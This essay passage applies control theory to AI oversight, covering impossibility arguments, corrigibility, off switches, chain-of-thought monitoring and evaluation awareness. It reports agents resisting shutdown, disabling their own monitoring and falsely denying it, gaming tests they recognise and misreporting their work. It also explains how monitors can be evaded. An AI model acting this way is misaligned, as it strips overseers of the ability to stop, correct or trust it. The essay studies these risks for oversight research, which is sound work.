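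When discussing an AI that makes all the decisions, Yampolskiy considers a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people would be so different from us that the AI would be working for somebody else. More generally, he argues that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours to be of much use, and that people are then neither in control nor safe.

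This last argument is weak. A doctor can share the patient's goal of getting better and still be useful because the doctor knows more about medicine. Yampolskiy's argument about control is stronger. People who hand over all their decisions have given up control, even if every decision turns out well.

Yampolskiy argues that between these extremes, people can only trade some control for some safety, without being certain of either. He concedes that a system with a suitable balance could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. That would count as success for most machines, but he doesn't think it is good enough here, because the worst outcome is human extinction, and he holds that there is no partial safety against that.

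Yampolskiy's standard requires control to be certain, so an AI with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe fails it just as an AI with a 50% chance does. A government deciding which to allow would care a great deal about the difference.

He also argues that if malicious users can't control the AI, the rest of us can't either, and that if they can, we may lose much more than control. This dilemma leaves out an AI that obeys only some people, much as only some people can withdraw money from a bank account. Prompt injection shows that such an AI is hard to build, but the dilemma doesn't prove that it's impossible.

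Yampolskiy looks at the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could presumably control simpler systems too. But a proof that such a superintelligence can't be controlled wouldn't show that simpler systems can't be, and Yampolskiy gives a simple tic-tac-toe program as an example of a fully controllable AI.

Yampolskiy is more cautious in his survey with Brcic than in his own paper. They mark the uncontrollability of AI as proven only in a non-rigorous sense and "under degenerate conditions". They mark uninterruptibility, the entry closest to what the manager of the refund agent cares about, as not proven, with results only under limited assumptions. They define control over a system as being able to get it into a desired subset of states, which for the manager could be just "stopped".

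They do conclude that results from logic rule out 100% guarantees of security. One is Rice's theorem, by which no program can always determine whether an arbitrary program has a given nontrivial property, such as never deleting a log. But engineers only need to check the program they are going to use, and they can write it in a way that makes checking easier.

Haider defines complete control of an AI as full predictability of its actions and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that such control is unattainable. That is probably right, but the definition is very demanding. A chess program that plays better than any human would not meet it, because nobody can predict the program's every move, even though anyone can turn it off.

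Yampolskiy's paper also quotes several people who are more optimistic. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers early failures to solve a problem weak evidence that it is impossible, unless they lead to a proof. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who work on the theory of AI, concede that it may be nearly impossible to control a much more intelligent system that is trying to escape. But they point out one key advantage: people design the system and choose its goals. The control theorist Edwin Chong calls the problem "controlling controllers" and thinks it is, at least in principle, not so different from textbook control problems.

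### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

Aguirre (2025) argues in *Control Inversion* that meaningful human control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable. He says such control requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

Constraints can decide a game between very unequal players, so the first objection, that people would lose to a faster and more strategic adversary regardless of the initial constraints, doesn't always hold. In chess, a careful amateur with a king and a queen will beat a perfect player who has only a king. Similarly, an agent that has no means of reaching the log can't delete it, however clever it is.

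The bigger worry is that the supervisor's list of possible events may be incomplete. If a forgotten password somewhere in the company's files opens the log server, the calculation about write access gives the wrong answer. Ramadge and Wonham's theorem would still be true, but an intelligent agent could get around the supervisor by finding an event that the engineers left out. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI announced earlier that year that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, by themselves, and it has since discovered several similar incidents.

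Aguirre's second reason applies even if the AI is perfectly aligned, meaning that it wants what people want. He imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of a rapidly growing company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or more than two weeks. Clark explains in *Import AI 435* that the company finds well-meaning ways to work around the executive, because otherwise it would spend most of its time waiting.

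If the company needs one decision for every hour of its own time, the executive receives 50 requests an hour. If each takes ten minutes, the executive can handle six an hour, and the other 44 either wait or go to somebody else.

This argument is strong for understanding a system and overriding its decisions, since both require a person to pay attention to individual decisions. It is weaker for emergency shutdown. For example, the executive could make the company's permission to spend money expire every 50 company hours (one executive hour) unless the executive renews it. If the executive is too slow to renew it, the company stops.

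That would be expensive, and somebody would soon suggest renewing the permission monthly or letting a faster deputy grant it. This is close to Aguirre's third reason, that competition and economic pressure push people to delegate decisions and neglect safeguards. It may well be the most realistic of the three, but it concerns what companies are likely to do, and they could in principle do otherwise.

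Aguirre allows that engineers might be able to build a controlled superintelligence by mathematically proving that systems meet their specifications and expanding the systems' capabilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. The paper is therefore better understood as a prediction about the current path than as a proof that control is impossible.

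Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, finds the analogy of the slow executive "quite persuasive". He adds that many of the problems Aguirre and others have warned about for years are now appearing in AI systems that people use.

### If the housemate closes the window

The worst-case calculations assume that the opponent will do the most harmful thing it can. If the housemate instead closes the window whenever the tenant asks, the furnace can again bring the house close to 35°C, up from a guaranteed 15°C, even though the house, furnace and window are the same.

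An AI's willingness to be stopped can make just as much difference. An agent that doesn't tend to delete its log can have write access to it even if nobody can block the deletion. The agent's speed can also help its manager. If it notices that it is sending refunds to the wrong people, it can pause long before the manager reads the first complaint. This is an important reply to the argument from speed, because a slow overseer has much less to do if the agent looks for reasons to stop.

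*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability. It shows that an agent with this property shuts down when appropriate, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. Corrigibility's ban on manipulation is essential, because without it an agent could obey every order to stop while persuading people not to give any.

Training can easily push a model in the other direction. Suppose an agent scores 1 point for each task it finishes and nothing for each task that someone halts, and a fifth of its tasks are halted. Its average score is 0.8. If it finds a way to prevent the halts, its average could rise to 1. Training that rewards only finished tasks would then reinforce this behaviour, although nobody intended it. Developers can avoid the problem, for instance by penalising interference with the halts, but only if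 they notice it.

The manager can also rely on an agent's willingness to follow instructions only as far as there is good evidence for it. A proof that an instructable agent behaves well doesn't show that a particular model is instructable.

### What models have done so far

The evidence from tests is mixed at best. Palisade Research's *shutdown resistance* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to complete a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

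More recently, the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI found that V4 Pro, the flagship model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, interfered with its shutdown mechanism in 40% of the relevant tests without added guardrails (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*). DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, which came out on 25 November 2026. Concordia says that its fee didn't depend on the results and that DeepSeek couldn't veto the findings. The researchers stress that these were scripted tests rather than live use. The 40% figure therefore doesn't show how often the model would resist in everyday work, where it might rarely face a shutdown in the middle of a task.

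OpenAI's two cases from October 2026 are different because they happened during ordinary work, which The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes as internal coding jobs. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching old chats, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second case, which came to light on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed the program's monitoring to match the version it was copying, then told the user that it hadn't.

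ABC News reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI has suggested this could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. According to the Korea Times, the company hasn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring.

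These explanations lead to different predictions. An overzealous agent should weaken its monitoring about equally often whether or not it has done anything wrong, and should leave the monitoring alone if clearly told that it must stay on. An agent that tends to evade monitoring should weaken it more often when the monitor would catch something, and might do so even against a clear instruction. Two incidents aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The false denial fits evasion somewhat better, but language models also make false statements about their work by mistake. OpenAI has found several other cases in which agents launched software with the monitoring switched off, and it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

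Neither of the October agents disobeyed an order to stop. Their behavior is evidence of a tendency to weaken oversight when it seems to conflict with a task, which is worrying but different from resisting shutdown. The test results from Palisade Research and Concordia are more direct evidence about shutdown. Together, these findings show that a manager can't assume current models will cooperate with attempts to stop them, though they don't suggest that the models resist every attempt.

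In both October cases, the agent could reach the monitoring that was supposed to watch it. Much as in the log example, access that the agent needed for a legitimate job also let it do something forbidden. OpenAI can fix this without knowing why the agents did it, by moving the monitoring out of their reach, and it is already working on making monitoring harder to disable. The DeepSeek result likewise involved a mechanism that the model could change, so it doesn't show that the model could have got past a switch on a separate system.

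People can also be unable to stop an AI for reasons unrelated to its goals. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether US authorities could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It found that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly and legally. Officials might not know where the system was running, and backup generators could keep a data centre going, as on-site power did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. If the company didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts, and even a completely passive AI would keep running in the meantime.

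An agent that resists being stopped can also make its off switch less reliable. Suppose an agent refuses 5% of stop orders, and its off switch fails 1% of the time for ordinary mechanical reasons. If the two are unrelated, the agent refuses and the switch fails in 0.05% of cases, or one in 2,000. But if the agent also disables the switch half the times it refuses, this happens in about 2.5% of cases, or one in 40. A company that tests its switch only with a cooperative agent would measure the 1% failure rate but miss the failures an agent causes, so it should also test the switch with an agent instructed to keep running.

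## Observability and human monitoring

Even a perfect off switch doesn't help if nobody notices that the refund agent is paying the wrong people. People who oversee an AI system have to judge from incomplete evidence whether something is going wrong, while there is still time to act. Observability in control theory is a different property. A system is observable in Kalman's sense if its inputs and outputs determine its starting state, which overseers rarely need to know.

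### What the readings contain and what people notice

Kalman's observability is a property of a set of equations. It concerns whether someone with the exact equations, perfect measurements and unlimited computing power could work out the system's state, even if no one does.

Observability can mean very little in practice. Suppose the two almost identical rooms from earlier, one of which loses heat 1% faster, share a single thermometer that shows their average temperature. The observability matrix has rank 2, so exact readings would determine both starting temperatures. But if one room starts 10 degrees warmer than outdoors and the other starts at the outdoor temperature, swapping these starting temperatures never changes the average by more than 0.02 degrees. A household thermometer can't show such a small difference, so the tenant can't tell from the readings which room started warmer.

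The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines *monitorability* as how well people can judge what a system is doing and whether it is working properly, based on its actions, its outputs and any other evidence they have. This requires less than Kalman's definition in one respect, because nobody has to work out the whole state, but it also requires a real person or monitoring program to reach the right answer, which Kalman's does not. The ISO/IEC condition that a system represent its states well enough for a controller to control it is closer to monitorability than to Kalman's property.

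A system can be observable without being easy for people to monitor, or the reverse. Suppose a developer runs an open model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each and records every layer's output while it reads a 300-token email. The record captures nearly all of the model's state, but it contains about 39 million numbers, and nobody can simply read off that the model is about to pay the wrong customer. An accountant can spot the mistake by comparing the day's payments with the day's orders, without looking at the model's activations.

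Monitors also make errors, which the rank test doesn't account for. Suppose the agent makes 500 refunds a day and five of them are wrong. A monitoring program that flags 95% of the wrong refunds and 2% of the correct ones will raise about 15 alarms a day, ten of them false. A manager who has learned that two-thirds of the alarms are false may not look closely at the real ones.

Software engineers use "observability" in another sense, to mean collecting logs, measurements and records of how requests move through a program so they can find out what went wrong. An observability product for the refund agent might store every email it read and every payment it made. These records are useful to a monitor, but they may not be enough to determine the agent's state, and it's possible that no one reads them.

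### A mistake about duality

In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy wrongly claim that "state controllability is impossible without observability", which they infer from Kalman's duality. The sentence dates from the survey's 2021 version and appears unchanged in the version published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in August 2023.

The cart with only a speed sensor is a counterexample, since its motor can drive it to any position and velocity although the sensor can't show where it is. Kalman's controllability matrix contains only A and B, not C, which describes the sensors. A controllable machine would therefore still be controllable if an engineer removed every sensor, even though it would then be completely unobservable.

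Duality links the controllability of one system to the observability of another, but Brcic and Yampolskiy apply it as if there were only one system. This works for some systems. The two almost identical rooms with a shared heater and an averaging thermometer are essentially their own dual, because transposing A changes nothing and the thermometer weights the rooms equally, just as the heater does. Such a system is controllable exactly when it is observable. The cart isn't its own dual, so duality doesn't let us infer its observability from its controllability.

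Steering by feedback from the outputs does need observation, and it requires the system to be detectable. Suppose an engineer wants a rule that parks the cart at position 0 using only the speed readings. Two identical carts start at rest, one at 0 and the other a metre away. Both sensors read zero, so the rule applies the same force to both carts. The carts then move in the same way and their readings stay the same, so they always remain a metre apart and at most one of them can end up at position 0.

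The argument works for any linear system. If two starting states produce the same readings and the difference between them doesn't die out, no feedback rule based on those readings can bring both to the same target. Detectability excludes exactly this case, so it is necessary for stabilizing the system with such a rule. Detectability and stabilizability together are sufficient.

Even this weaker property is needed only when the starting state is unknown. If the engineer knows where the cart starts, the motor can park it without a sensor, as long as the equations are exact and nothing disturbs the cart.

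The correction matters for AI because a model can be controlled without anyone being able to infer its entire internal state, which the false version would rule out. For example, a switch that stops an agent whatever state it is in works without anyone observing the agent. The mistake has little effect on the rest of the survey, since Brcic and Yampolskiy say that by control they usually mean output controllability.

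They also list a sounder limit from information theory: a controller can reduce the uncertainty about a system only by as much information as it has observed. For example, a dial might have eight equally likely positions and a sensor that shows only whether the position is odd or even. By turning the dial one click whenever the position is odd, the controller can cut the possible positions from eight to four, but no rule for turning it can do better. A reset button could do better even without a sensor, so the limit applies only to the extra reduction that observation makes possible.

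### What a reply reveals about the model's state

The state of a language model is a better candidate for Kalman's question than one might expect. In Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, four of the five authors had also written *Taming AI Bots*, and here they turn from controllability to observability. They describe a model that writes by itself as

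y(t) = φ(x(t))

u(t) = π(y(t))

x(t+1) = x(t) without its first token and with u(t) added at the end

The state x is the last c tokens of text, where c is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. The function φ is the model's computation, and y is the resulting pattern of activations. The function π picks the next token u, which becomes part of the next state. A user sees the tokens but not the activations.

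Kalman came to distinguish steering a system's state to zero from steering it away from zero, and the same distinction applies to observing a model's state. A model is *observable* if its outputs reveal the starting text, and *reconstructible* if they reveal the present text. Liu, Soatto and colleagues prove that if φ and π involve no randomness, the present text is always reconstructible after c tokens. By then the model's output has pushed all other text out of the state, so anyone who has read that output has read the entire state.

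Suppose that a model can read only four tokens at once, that each word is one token and that a customer writes "my boots have split". After the model replies "we are very sorry", the state no longer contains the complaint. Someone who saw only the reply would know the present state exactly but might not be able to work out what the customer wrote. Seeing the complaint as well would let them know the state at every step.

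The text determines the activations, because the model computes them by a fixed rule. A developer with the weights can therefore get the same activations by running the same text through the model, but a customer without the weights can't. Kalman's definition of observability doesn't distinguish between the developer and the customer, because it assumes that the observer knows the system's equations.

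This reassuring result depends on the model passing only words to its next step. Liu, Soatto and colleagues show that for some models that pass on a vector instead, an observer can recover neither the starting state nor the present one. The observer can't always recover even a text with the same meaning, defined as one that produces the same activations in the model. They prove only that such models exist, so a particular model that passes on a vector might still be observable.

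The result also fails when the model has a hidden system prompt, as nearly every commercial chatbot does. The researchers tested this on two open models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, always choosing the most probable next token. They gave each model 100 different single-token system prompts and compared the text it wrote, up to 100 tokens long. They also tried system prompts that were averages of ten token vectors, and a simple memory that blends the m most likely next tokens into a vector after each step, for m from 1 to 20. The table shows the largest share of hidden settings that produced identical text.

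| What the user doesn't know | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt of one token | 35% | 20% |
| A system prompt that averages ten token vectors | 70% | 15% |
| The number m in the memory | 80% | 30% |

About 35 of the 100 hidden one-token system prompts were impossible to tell apart using GPT-2's text, even though nearly all the prompts produced different activations.

The user's prompt affects how well hidden system prompts can be told apart. In a linear system the input wouldn't matter, because an engineer can subtract the effect of any known input. For GPT-2, the researchers searched for the user prompt that best separated 1,000 hidden system prompts, and the largest group of indistinguishable ones shrank to about 1%. The search allowed vectors that nobody could type, so an ordinary customer would do worse.

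These are old models, and the system prompt was only one token long, compared with the shoe company's 2,000 tokens of instructions. A longer prompt presumably leaves more traces in the replies. But a single rule in it, such as "If a customer mentions a lawyer, refund twice the price", could go undetected for months because it changes very little until a customer mentions a lawyer.

Whether the agent is observable therefore depends on who is looking. The company wrote the system prompt and can include it in the text it examines, so the theorem applies to the company but not to the customer. Liu, Soatto and colleagues point out that the provider can control the very differences that the user can't see. (They call these hidden sequences of activations "feelings", partly in jest, after a definition from the American Psychological Association, and don't suggest that the models are sentient.)

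### Reading an agent's reasoning

Nobody can read millions of activations, so overseers look for text they can read. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is now typical to have one advanced AI agent monitor another. The monitor reviews the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it acts.

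An agent's reasoning can reveal things that its actions don't. If the refund agent sends €80 to a new bank account, the payment looks the same whether the customer has changed banks or a fraudster has hidden an instruction in an attachment. A monitor might find the sentence "the attached document tells me to use this account" in the agent's reasoning and hold the payment. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the reasoning do better than those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. It also finds that current models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

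The paper also argues that, for most practical purposes, the reasoning doesn't have to faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, as long as a monitor can use it to identify what matters about the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. This resembles the difference between a system's state and one chosen output. The manager only needs to know that the payment is likely to be wrong, not why the agent picked that account.

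But this evidence may get worse. UK AISI warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless people acted, and on 2 December it reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the December findings, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

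*Chain-of-thought controllability* could make reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* defines it as a model's ability to control its written reasoning in ways that make it harder to monitor. The name is confusing because the model is the controller here and its own reasoning is what it controls, so a low score is good for oversight. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* found that models follow instructions less well in their reasoning than in their final answers. OpenAI said it would report the score for its new frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

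### When the agent recognises a test

The cart rolls the same way, and its speed sensor gives the same reading, whether or not an engineer is watching. Kalman's equation y = Cx has no term for the observer. But if an AI agent can recognise a test, its output may depend on the observer as well as on the state.

Suppose one refund agent never cheats and another cheats except when it recognises a test. Like the two carts a metre apart, they produce the same outputs as long as the company observes them only in tests they recognise, and the difference between them doesn't fade. No rule based on those tests can treat the two agents differently, even if the company runs 10,000 tests instead of 100.

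Real models now show some of this behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that contained a forbidden shortcut as bait. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the share only from 57% to 53%. The evidence comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

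The same post describes how easily a human observer can be misled. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, and at first blamed the remaining cases on faulty graders. A closer look showed that the numbers the model said it was using weren't the ones in its code. Anyone could have compared the two, but the model's description was convincing enough to discourage a check.

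The direction of the effect fits earlier experiments. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. He put the rate of such awareness at 1–2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models.

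A model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls such a change in behaviour evaluation sensitivity, and its absence evaluation invariance. An invariant agent could recognise every test without making the results any less reliable. Anthropic looked for a link between awareness and behaviour in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. This was true of 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

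cheema objects that this shows little about which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without knowing both, nobody can correct the test results. Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of the tests it recognises and in 30% of the situations it takes for real work. If it recognises 40% of tests, the testers will measure a cheating rate of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30%, or 20%. If the next version recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 10%, even though the agent cheats as often as before in real work.

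*Where we are on evaluation awareness* compares the problem to the observer effect, in which a measurement disturbs what it measures, as when a cold thermometer slightly cools a cup of tea. A physicist can calculate the heat the thermometer absorbs and correct for it, and the correction stays the same over time. But with an AI model, the size of the disturbance depends on what the model has learned about its testers and can change with every new version. The review also mentions that Claude Mythos acted on awareness of a test without leaving a trace in its chain of thought, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning can miss such awareness.

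Testers can measure part of the effect by adding or removing signs of a test, as in the experiments above, but only for signs they have thought of. They can also make tests look more like ordinary work. For example, the shoe company could replay last month's complaints instead of inventing new ones, but an agent that looked up the orders could recognize the test because most of those customers would already have been refunded.
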